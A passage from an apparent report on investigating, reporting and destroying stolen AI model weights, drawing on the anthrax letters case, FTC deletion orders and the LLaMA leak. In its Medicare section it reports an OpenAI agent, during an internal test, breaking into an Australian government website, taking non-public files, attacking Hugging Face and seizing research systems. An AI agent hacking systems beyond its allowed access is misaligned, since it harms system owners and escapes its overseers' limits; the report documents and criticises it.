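The FBI kept the laboratories' work separate, and according to the National Research Council, most of them did not know what the others were doing. Separation limits leaks and stops one laboratory's opinion from influencing another's, but somebody has to combine the results. The FBI had no unit equipped to oversee such a complex scientific investigation until it created one in 2003.

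Using several laboratories helped correct at least one mistake. An early examination found silicon in the powder, and an Army scientist said publicly that somebody had treated the spores to make them spread more easily. Sandia National Laboratories later used a more sensitive microscope and found the silicon inside the spores, where it had accumulated naturally. The scientist withdrew his claim in 2008. A laboratory that finds an alarming ability in a seized model should ask a second laboratory to repeat the test before anyone announces the result.

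The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on nuclear forensics, the examination of seized radioactive material, sensibly puts making the material safe first, then preserving the evidence, then analysing it. A different team can do each step. With stolen weights, local police could disconnect and guard the machine, a digital forensics unit could hash and copy the files, and specialists could open them later.

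### Collecting samples for comparison

The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Investigators identified 15 American and three foreign laboratories that had it. In November 2001, a technician growing spores from the letters noticed that a few colonies had an unusual texture and colour. Investigators used this clue to narrow the search, reasoning that if mutations had caused the differences, a laboratory stock with the same mutations might be the source.

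In February 2002 the FBI issued subpoenas for samples of every Ames stock in the American laboratories. It collected 1,070 samples, while its contractors developed tests for four of the mutations. By early 2007 they had tested 1,059 samples and found all four mutations in eight. Investigators traced all eight to a flask called RMR-1029 at the Army institute. The microbiologist Bruce Ivins had created the stock in that flask in 1997 for vaccine research, and he looked after it.

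The National Research Council criticised how the FBI built the collection. The subpoena did not require laboratories to explain where each stock came from, and it told them to take bacteria from several colonies without specifying how many. The laboratories sent two samples of each stock, but the FBI tested only one, which made it hard to measure how often the tests failed. The FBI also regrew the bacteria before testing them, which could have changed the proportions of the mutations.

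Anyone collecting models to compare with seized weights could make similar mistakes. Each model needs a record of its developer, version, date and any earlier model it came from, and its files should stay at their original precision.

### What the genetic match established

The Department of Justice said that Ivins's flask had been conclusively identified as the parent of the letter spores. The National Research Council later reviewed the genetic results using four terms, ranked from weakest to strongest: "consistent with", "suggest", "indicate" and "demonstrate". It found the results consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but said they did not demonstrate it.

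The same mutations might have arisen independently in another stock, a possibility that the FBI had not rigorously explored. The collection may also have missed some stocks. The physical evidence showed that somebody had grown new spores rather than filling the envelopes straight from the flask. The National Research Council concluded that the available science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

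The government also had laboratory records, interviews and other evidence, which the reviewers did not assess. The flask was a strong lead, since none of the samples from other sources had all four mutations. But the eight matching samples were all related, so they were not eight independent matches. Even a certain match would not have identified the sender, because up to 377 people had access at some time to the secure laboratories in the two buildings where the institute kept or used the spores.

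Comparing weights can establish origin more firmly than comparing anthrax stocks, because two stocks can develop the same mutation independently, but separately trained models do not arrive at the same large matrices by chance. The examiner's report should still define the terms it uses for the strength of evidence, as the reviewers did. For example, a shared tokenizer is "consistent with" copying, while matching hashes "demonstrate" that two files are identical.

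### The collection Iowa State University destroyed

On 9 October 2001, news outlets wrongly reported that somebody had stolen the anthrax from a laboratory in Iowa. The state's governor posted guards at several laboratories, including one at Iowa State University. The university's anthrax collection dated from 1928 and had grown to hundreds of vials, according to the Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state*. The university destroyed the entire collection on 11 and 12 October.

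The Iowa State Daily's *Officials don’t regret destroying their anthrax sample* (2001) reports that before destroying the collection, officials considered its value for research and teaching and whether other institutions had similar samples. Guarding it would have cost $30,000 a month. They also had someone consult the FBI. Norman Cheville, the veterinary dean, said the FBI replied that the samples were not important to the investigation.

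The FBI could not yet have known this with any confidence. It recovered its first anthrax letter on 12 October, the day the university finished destroying the vials. Investigators learned about the unusual colonies in November and first requested samples for comparison the following February. *The Ames strain* (O'Rourke, 2001) reports that Cheville said the collection did not include the Ames strain. The loss therefore probably did no harm, but nobody can now test the vials to check Cheville's account.

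The owner of a stolen model will often want the police to delete the copy as soon as they identify it. But investigators may later need to know whether the thief retrained it, added a backdoor or trained it on private data. If the thief did alter the copy, it may be the only evidence of the changes. The police should keep it until prosecutors, the defence and the owner have had a chance to say what they want to test.

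But if every hash matches a reference copy that will remain available, the seized weights contain nothing that the reference copy lacks. The police may be able to delete them early once the defence has checked the match, provided they keep the records of who had the files and what that person did with them. Storing the drive costs little, but somebody could steal the weights until they are deleted.

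### The rejected sample and its duplicate

On 27 February 2002, Ivins and a technician prepared samples of four anthrax stocks, including RMR-1029, for the FBI's collection. The collection's staff rejected them because the bacteria were in homemade tubes of growth medium instead of the commercial tubes the FBI had specified. According to the Department of Justice, a laboratory at the Army institute then destroyed its set of the samples, although The New York Sun's *FBI Destroyed Unique Anthrax Strain* attributes the destruction to the FBI.

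The FBI may have been stricter than the rules required when it rejected the samples. The instructions, which the National Research Council reprints, named a brand of tube "or equivalent", so the FBI could perhaps have accepted the samples or at least asked whether the homemade tubes would affect the result.

Ivins submitted replacements in April, and the new sample from RMR-1029 contained none of the four mutations. A duplicate of the February sample had gone to Paul Keim, a microbiologist at Northern Arizona University whose laboratory had identified the Ames strain in the letters (Moughty, *Paul Keim*, 2011). Keim still had the duplicate when the FBI asked for it in late 2006, and it contained all four mutations.

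The Department of Justice treated the difference as evidence that Ivins had misled investigators. The FBI had sampled the flask 30 times according to its instructions and found at least three of the mutations every time. But 30 tests cannot rule out an occasional failure. If the procedure missed all four mutations 5% of the time, there would still be a 21% chance of seeing no such failure in 30 tests:

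0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Ivins might also have taken bacteria from a single colony, as he normally did, which could have missed the mutations. The government replied that his supervisor had told him and others at a March meeting not to use single colonies. The National Research Council judged that the government had overstated the genetic evidence that the April sample came from another source.

Prosecutors could point to the contrast between the duplicate and the April sample, while a defence lawyer could argue that a guilty man would have had little reason to submit a correct sample in February. Prosecutors could answer that Ivins had apparently believed at first that his stock contained no mutations.

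An agency that receives a badly documented copy of weights should record the fault and keep the copy. A court may refuse to rely on it, but it could still lead investigators to better evidence. The agency needs a sealed original and a working copy anyway, and another organisation should control one of them so that a single mistake or dishonest employee cannot destroy both. That organisation could store an encrypted copy without the key. The anthrax duplicate had no equivalent protection, so Keim's laboratory had to be able to contain live bacteria.

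### When an examiner becomes a suspect

Ivins helped the FBI from the start. In October 2001 he examined some of the powder, described it as extremely pure and said these were "not 'garage' spores". In January 2002 he gave agents sketches and photographs suggesting that a former colleague's anthrax resembled the letter material and that his own did not. At the March meeting, he heard how laboratories should take samples so that the tests could detect the mutations. He delivered his April sample 12 days later. He had access to the flask until the FBI secured it in April 2004.

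The Department of Justice concluded that Ivins had sent the letters alone. It cited the genetic match, his unexplained nights alone in the laboratory before the letters were posted, and his fear that his vaccine programme would fail. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek charges. The case never went to trial, and his guilt remains disputed.

His role was a problem whether or not he was guilty. If he was guilty, he could have followed the investigation and misled it for years. If he was innocent, his early help gave investigators reasons to suspect him, and a defence lawyer could have challenged any evidence he had handled. The Army institute had a broader conflict of interest, because it examined the letters, helped to write the sampling instructions, received the samples and owned the flask.

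Police investigating a stolen model could face a similar problem, because the employee who knows the model best may also be the thief. If they ask this person for the reference copy, they could receive a checkpoint that does not match the stolen one. The police should therefore obtain access records before asking the model's team for help. Someone outside the team should export the reference copy and check it against hashes that the company signed before the theft.

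### Who should examine stolen weights

No examiner has all the necessary skills and no interest in the result.

| Examiner | Main strengths | Possible conflicts | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Reference copy, hardware, knowledge of the model | May employ the thief or want to hide poor security | Supply hashes, the reference copy and earlier test results |
| Rival laboratory | Experience with models of the same size | Would gain from seeing the weights, or may be a suspect | Check the method and compare small parts of the model |
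| Government institute | Secure premises, staff who test many models | May favour the prosecution or want the model for the state | Hold the weights and lead the examination |
| Court's expert | Answers to the judge, and both sides can question the findings | May have worked for the owner or a rival | Repeat the important tests and supervise the defence's access |

A government institute should usually lead, because it can protect the weights and does not sell a competing model. The court's expert should be able to use the institute's machines but choose the tests independently. This arrangement is less convincing if the government took the weights from a foreign state or wants to use them itself. In that case, the court should look for an expert outside the government, even if security clearance delays the work.

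The owner can start examining the weights immediately, so it is reasonable for it to do an urgent first check, such as whether the files match one of its models. Somebody independent should repeat any test that matters in court. The FBI had less choice about who examined the anthrax in 2001 because it had not built its own laboratory for the work. A government that wants an independent examination of stolen weights needs to hire the staff and buy the computers before a theft.

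Rivals can help examine a seized model without receiving all of it. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes up about 34 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, or one part in 60,000 of a 2-terabyte checkpoint. That is enough to show a close match between the seized copy and the owner's, but not enough to run the model. The rival would learn the matrix's dimensions and perhaps a little about the owner's training methods. An examiner with the full weights would still have to test what the model does.

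### How weights differ from anthrax

Investigators swabbed 621 postboxes for anthrax, found heavy contamination in one opposite Princeton University, and concluded that the sender had posted the letters there. A checkpoint leaves no such physical trace as it crosses a network, so investigators have to rely on logs, which may be incomplete or under the thief's control.

A missing sample can also reveal a theft. When investigators reviewed the records of Ivins's flask, they found 14 unrecorded withdrawals and about 220 millilitres unaccounted for. Measuring the flask was not a reliable safeguard, though, because a thief could have grown a large batch from a very small amount. Copying model weights leaves all of the developer's files in place.

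Bacteria mutate as they grow, and these mutations gave investigators their main clue to the source. Exact copies of a checkpoint have no such differences. If the police find the same files on three computers, an examiner cannot tell from the weights alone which copy came first. The examiner can distinguish the copies only if the owner put a different watermark in each one or someone later changed them.

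Tests can use up a small anthrax sample, but examiners can read the same weights any number of times, so they can correct a mistake or try a better method years later. The National Research Council urged the government to keep all the remaining anthrax evidence because newer DNA sequencing might strengthen or weaken the link to the flask. Preserved weights allow the same kind of review, but every examiner with access to the full files could copy them without changing the original.

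## When to report and when to analyse: OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach

Examiners can return to preserved weights years later, but a warning becomes less useful every day it is delayed. In 2026 OpenAI spent about a month checking the facts before it told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. Nobody stole weights in that incident, or apparently in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the two cases are good evidence of the harm delay causes and of how little information a first notice needs to be useful.

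### Where the time went

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The break-in happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July. That doesn't fit Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which gives 84 days as the time between the break-in and OpenAI's email.

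| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | Neither OpenAI nor the government reported noticing the break-in |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its website |
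| 15 to 24 September | 9 days | The news reached the prime minister, who made it public |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew of the breach. Its security team found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the discovery a day earlier. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between finding the breach and sending its email to "validating and investigating the facts".

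In the short email it finally sent, OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had used this to read parts of some program files, list other files and create a small test file. It added that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. The statement about patient records may have taken weeks to check, but the rest probably did not, and OpenAI could have sent it in August with a note that the review was continuing. It could also have told the government in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

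OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. A minister later admitted that staff checked it once a day and often received hoaxes there. The agency confirmed the flaw five days after the email arrived, and the email gave it enough information to start repairs. But KBIA reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

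The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. On 29 September, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported OpenAI's apology and its plan for an Australian task force. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in early October.

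The delay seems to have done little damage, since the website held no patient records. But anyone else who found the flaw could still have exploited it in the meantime. If model weights were stolen, a 29-day delay would give the thief time to copy, sell and retrain the model.

A victim notified late can also lose evidence. If a company that keeps its logs for 90 days had been notified on day 84, it would have had only six days to save the earliest ones. Other incidents have also taken months to detect or confirm. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The article's advice that companies keep audit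 logs longer is sensible, although Mitiga has a commercial interest in security.

### The earlier notice from Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew by then that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed technical reports on 26 August, 41 days after the first announcement.

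If Hugging Face had waited for a full account, its users would have had no warning for six weeks, and other companies would have had less reason to check whether their agents were responsible. Even four days mattered, because agents in later OpenAI tests took control of part of the company's research systems on 19 July, the day before it made the connection.

Early announcements also leave room for speculation. A week after Hugging Face's notice, Combs (2026) was already questioning OpenAI's account in the headline *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* That risk is acceptable when users may need to protect themselves. But a public announcement about stolen weights would also warn the thief, so a finder should report as quickly as Hugging Face did, but privately.

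### What the law requires

Most data breach laws apply only when someone obtains personal information. Gold (2026) points out in *A new day has dawned* that weight theft may therefore trigger none of them. Gold, a lawyer who advises companies on breaches, says companies risk alarming the public unnecessarily if they disclose a theft and facing penalties if they stay silent. The laws could apply if the model had memorised patient records or other personal data.

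Newer AI laws do mention weights, but most require more than a theft:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does theft without injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weight theft that causes death or bodily injury, among other incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | No |
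| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not by itself |
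| EU code of practice | A serious security breach, including the removal of weights | 5 days after the developer learns its model is involved | The AI Office | Yes |
| US securities rules | A security incident that matters to investors in a listed company | 4 business days after the company decides that it matters | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes, if it matters to investors |
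| US critical-infrastructure law | A substantial security incident at a company the law covers | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it happened | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Probably |

Some of these rules were still changing in 2026, so a company should check the current text before relying on a deadline. The critical-infrastructure duty, for example, depends on a final rule that CISA had repeatedly postponed. New York's legislature amended its law before it took effect. The original version covered a weight theft that clearly increased the risk of serious harm, while the amended one closely follows California's definitions.

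California's SB 53 has a serious gap. A developer could learn that a criminal group has its best model and have no duty to tell the state until the theft causes an injury. By then, the group may have made so many copies that police cannot recover them all. The developer should still report the theft voluntarily.

The EU code is a better fit for stolen weights. Its signatories agree to send a short first report within five days, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Developers that haven't signed must still report serious incidents under the AI Act, but a theft alone does not appear to qualify as one.

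The securities rule covers a theft even if it causes no injury, but the public filing it requires could warn the thief. The company may leave out technical details that would interfere with its response. The US Attorney General can also allow a delay if publication would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

Australia has not yet made AI safety reporting mandatory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that a government review after the breach recommended that officials "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but they create no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* incorrectly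 describes the decision as requiring companies to report immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten weaknesses in AI safeguards. They include the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A duty to report near misses could cover a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

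#### Whether a finder has to report

None of the rules in the table requires an ordinary person who finds stolen weights to report them, though California's system accepts voluntary reports from the public. Under US federal law, staying silent about another person's crime is not normally an offence, but actively hiding a serious crime can be.

A cloud host usually has no duty to report either if the stolen copy is in a customer's account and nobody broke into the host's own systems. US law requires online providers to report apparent child abuse images they find, but has no similar rule for model weights. In the EU, a hosting company must tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A stolen model might meet that test if the customer was using it to attack hospitals, but probably not if the customer was only storing it.

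The host also has to respect the customer's privacy. The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that store files for the public from disclosing the contents without consent or a legal order. It makes an exception for emergencies involving death or serious injury. Another exception lets a provider give police material that it found by accident and that appears to relate to a crime. That exception does not cover disclosure to the model's owner, so the host should involve a lawyer and may need to call the police before contacting the owner.

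### Reporting first or analysing first

Waiting for firmer facts can prevent false accusations. Officials initially thought OpenAI's agents might have affected three other Australian websites, but found that the agents' activity there was apparently normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A cloud host that reported every large model on its servers as stolen would nearly always be wrong, because most are open-weight models. A premature report could bring the police to an innocent customer's office, or alert the thief if an employee of the model's owner is involved.

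But a finder who tries to establish the facts alone may destroy evidence. Opening the files could run malicious code, send an alert through a canary or change their last-accessed dates. Meanwhile, the thief can keep copying the weights. The finder also lacks the owner's list of hashes, and checking the files against it could answer a question in an hour that might otherwise take weeks.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that the files are stolen weights, H the harm that reporting now would prevent if they are, and C the cost of a false alarm. Reporting now is better if

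p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, after rearranging,

p > C / (C + H)

If the harm H is 20 times the harm C from a false alarm, the finder should report once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A folder of large files alone does not raise p that high. It might if a settings file names an unreleased model or the folder contains the optimiser's state, which developers seldom publish. Nobody can measure H or C precisely, but a private report harms an innocent customer much less than a public accusation, so it needs less evidence.

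#### A short notice with dated updates

A finder can usually avoid choosing between reporting and analysing by sending a short notice first and adding facts later. The EU's network security directive, NIS2, requires something similar from cloud companies when a serious incident affects their own services. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that.

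The Medicare case is a partial test of this approach. OpenAI's short email gave Services Australia enough information to confirm the flaw within a few days. If OpenAI had sent it on 13 August, the agency could have started repairs four weeks earlier. But the email went to a mailbox full of hoaxes and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. An earlier email to the same address might have met the same delays.

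A first notice should therefore go to a named person, by phone and in writing, and the sender should ask that person to confirm that they have read it. The notice should separate what the sender has seen from what the sender suspects, because readers may treat an early guess as a finding. It should also give a date for the next update. Without one, the sender may keep waiting for complete facts, and the recipient will not know whether silence means that nothing has changed.

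OpenAI's own reporting framework, published six days after the Medicare email, partly follows this approach. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" and intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. The framework came with six case reports but did not appear to mention the Medicare breach. A direct call would also help a victim more than a quickly published notice.

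### A cloud host finds a suspected copy

Suppose a cloud host receives a complaint that a customer's server is attacking other computers. A technician checks the server and finds 400 files of 5 gigabytes each in a folder named after an unreleased model.

#### The first hour

The technician should write down the time, the folder's location and the names and sizes of the files, without opening them or copying them to another machine. The host should then block the server's outgoing traffic, because someone could copy out all 2 terabytes over a fast connection in under half an hour.

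The host should block the traffic completely, rather than slow it, unless the police ask it not to. Slowing the connection might make the customer suspect a fault and let investigators watch what happens. At 10 megabits per second, sending 2 terabytes would take about 18 days, but a copy that the thief had compressed to a sixteenth of its size would take only 28 hours.

If the server is a virtual machine, the host can usually pause it and save its memory, which contains the evidence that disappears first. The host should also suspend the automatic deletion of logs and stop routine backups from making more copies of the weights. A snapshot of the disk preserves the files if the customer has set them to be deleted automatically, but it is another complete copy of the weights, so the host should encrypt it, limit access to two or three people and start a custody log.

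By the end of the hour, the host's lawyer and head of security should know about the files and have decided how to contact the police.

#### The first day

The host should rule out an open-weight model before accusing the customer. Hugging Face publishes SHA-256 hashes for the large files it stores, so the host can spend half an hour hashing the suspected copy and then look for matches. Hashing involves the customer's data, so the lawyer should approve it first.

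If there is no match, the host should send the police a one-page notice that gives

- when and where the technician found the files;
- their number, total size and folder name;
- why the host suspects theft, and what it does not know;
- what it has blocked, paused or copied;
- a phone number that someone answers at any hour, and the time of the next update.

The notice should say explicitly that the host is reporting a suspected crime. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. In the United States, police can require the host to preserve its records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and can extend this by another 90 days.

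The host or the police should also contact the owner's security team and ask for someone outside the group that built the model. The owner can send its list of hashes to the host, which can then tell whoever the law allows how many match. This way, none of the customer's files have to leave the server. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard way for the company that controls an AI system to disclose evidence about it to outside investigators, and very little work on moving evidence between organisations.

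#### The third day

The second notice should give the result of the hash comparison. If the files match, it should also state how much data left the server before the block, when it left and where it went. Ordinary network records may show this without anyone examining the model. If a large transfer went to another cloud company, the police should contact that company immediately instead of waiting for the full investigation.

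If the hashes match neither the owner's list nor any public model, the thief may have quantised or retrained the weights. The host should keep the server isolated, tell the police and the owner that the match is still uncertain, and not run the model to find out. A qualified examiner can compare the weights under a warrant.

The owner should now be checking its own legal duties. A developer that has signed the EU code has two days left to report the theft if it learned of it on the first day. If the theft has already caused an injury, New York's 72-hour deadline may also be about to expire.

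#### The fifteenth day

By now the police should normally have a warrant and custody of the evidence. The host's third notice should list every copy it has made, including snapshots and backups, and name the person responsible for each. The host should not delete any copy until the police confirm in writing that they no longer need it for the case. If the investigation has found no sign of theft, the host should restore the customer's server and explain what it did.

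California sets the same deadline for the owner if the owner discovered on the first day that the theft had injured someone. The owner should send what it knows even if an examiner is still studying the weights.

#### Who needs the technical details

Responders can isolate the server, save logs, compute hashes and send all three notices without loading the weights or running the model. An examiner needs to open the files only if investigators cannot identify them from the hashes or have a question they cannot answer from the logs.

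The police need the full logs, the customer's identity and the custody record, with a warrant where the law requires one. The owner needs the hashes, the access dates and anything that suggests how the theft happened, so it can fix the weakness. A regulator usually needs only a description of the incident, its dates and the remaining uncertainties. Other cloud hosts may need the hashes to search their own systems, but not the suspect's name. None of them should get the weights by email or shared folder.

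The public should receive a warning as soon as people can do something to protect themselves, even if the thief learns from it that the police are investigating.

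## Destroying copies: deletion orders of the US Federal Trade Commission and the LLaMA leak

Once a seized copy is no longer needed, someone has to destroy it and be able to prove they did. The closest legal precedents come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that has made companies delete AI models built on wrongly obtained data. Those companies had known addresses and businesses to protect. The people who downloaded Meta's LLaMA model after it leaked in March 2023 were mostly anonymous, and no deletion could undo the leak.

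### Orders to delete a model

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. According to the FTC (2021), it turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum agreed to a settlement in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in May.

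The company had 30 days to delete photos and videos from closed accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) made without the user's express consent, and to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the company had completed each deletion.

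Everalbum could keep material that the law required it to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why and, within 30 days of the legal duty ending, swear that it had deleted the material. A court that orders the destruction of stolen weights could copy this arrangement to stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent.

The law firm Mintz (2024) explains that the FTC had already used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected data on Facebook users. Earlier violators had often kept their algorithms. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Similar orders followed against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid also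 had to tell third parties to delete what they had received.

The most recent case ended in a weaker order. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, which used them to train face recognition models. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, but the order only bars future misrepresentations about privacy, according to Mondaq's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return To Section 5 Deception Complaints*. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later Clarifai told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had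 used them. Its assurance about sharing apparently covered only the photos, so a customer could still have one of the models.

New deletion orders for models may become rare. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* notes that the government's AI plan also calls for the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC still orders companies to delete personal data, most recently the education company Illuminate in June 2026.

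### What a sworn statement proves

A sworn statement makes a named person responsible. If a copy turns up later, prosecutors may be able to charge that person with perjury, so the signatory has a good reason to search the backups before signing.

But the statement doesn't show that no copy exists. The signatory may not know about a checkpoint that an engineer saved on a rented server two years earlier. A dishonest signatory is hard to catch, because a hidden copy on an unplugged drive leaves nothing for an outsider to notice.

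Under the Everalbum order, the FTC could check the statement by demanding records within ten days, interviewing employees who agreed to talk, and posing as a customer. The order lasts at least 20 years, so a former employee could expose a false statement long after the company made it. It also binds people who work with the company and know about the order, but probably not an independent customer who had already bought the software.

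None of this works well against a thief, as Linwei Ding's false deletion statement to Google showed. A court can reasonably accept a sworn statement from a cloud host or an expert witness with a reputation to lose, especially if it can inspect their logs. It should ask a suspect for the devices and passwords as well as a sworn statement.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. BitTorrent needs no central server, so neither Meta nor the police had a single machine they could shut down to stop the copying.

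Meta sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. Under US copyright law, a site that ignores a valid notice risks liability for what its users post, so large sites usually comply. The notices removed some easy ways to get the weights, which probably stopped a few casual users. They could not remove copies from private drives or BitTorrent. Their legal basis was also uncertain, because copyright may not protect weights that a training program produces automatically.

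Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smallest model on a laptop when it was quantised to 4 bits per weight, or about 4 gigabytes. Users made and shared quantised and fine-tuned versions of the models, which a search for the hashes of Meta's original files would have missed.

A simple calculation shows why later deletion could not recall the model. If each of n holders independently deletes their copy with probability q, the probability that every copy disappears is

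qⁿ

If each of three holders has a 99% chance of deleting their copy, the chance that all three do so is 97%. With 1,000 holders it is about 1 in 23,000, and the real chance for the leaked LLaMA weights was lower still because many holders had no intention of deleting them. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so it had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the original.

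Destroying a copy therefore doesn't establish that the theft is over. A witness can check a drive's serial number and watch it go into a furnace, but investigators also have to know about every other device the weights may have reached. Sometimes they can make a good case that no other copy exists. If the thief's machine has sent out only 5 gigabytes since the theft, and any useful compressed copy would be at least 20, no useful copy left over that connection. Someone could still have copied the model to a portable drive, so investigators would also need camera footage or the computer's record of attached devices. Without such evidence, the owner should assume that another copy exists and keep looking for it.

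### How to erase a drive

Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the computer's index and leaves the data on the drive until something else replaces it. The standard American advice on erasure is NIST's SP 800-88, whose second revision became final in September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, divide the methods into three levels. Clearing protects against ordinary recovery software, purging protects against a well-equipped laboratory and may leave the drive usable, and destroying gives the same protection as purging but makes the drive unusable. NIST (2025) explains that the final version leaves most technical details to the industry standard IEEE 2883, so an agency should look there for the exact commands.

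#### Overwriting

Overwriting replaces the data in every location the user can reach. One pass is normally enough on a working hard disk, and the draft advises against the old practice of making up to 39 passes.

Overwriting is much less reliable on solid-state drives because they have spare memory cells and keep moving data to spread the wear. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but makes only 900 available to the user. The other 124 gigabytes could hold several copies of a heavily compressed frontier model. Many drives have a built-in command that also erases this spare space, but the agency has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

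#### Erasing the encryption key

If a drive contains only encrypted weights, destroying every copy of the key makes them unreadable. This takes a fraction of a second, compared with over half an hour to overwrite 2 terabytes. It is sometimes the only option for cloud storage, because the customer cannot reach the physical disks.

The method fails if anyone stored the weights on the drive before turning on encryption, or if a backup of the key survives. It suits the police's own encrypted images, because the police record where the keys are in the custody log. If the agency split the key into two numbers, destroying every copy of one is enough in principle. It should still destroy both, along with any complete key left on the machine that opened the image. The police should not rely on this method for a thief's encrypted drive, because an accomplice may have the password.

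#### Destroying the device

The most certain method is to burn or melt the drive. A bullet hole leaves much of the data intact, and a strong magnet does not reliably erase flash memory. The draft also advises against shredding or crushing drives with sensitive data, because modern storage is so dense. A one-terabyte memory card measures 15 by 11 millimetres, so a fragment two millimetres square holds about 24 gigabytes on average. Reading such a fragment would be extremely difficult, but a state intelligence service might think a frontier model was worth the effort.

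An agency can combine the methods by erasing the encryption key on site and then sending the drive to a furnace. Anyone who steals the drive on the way gets only encrypted data.

#### Checking the result

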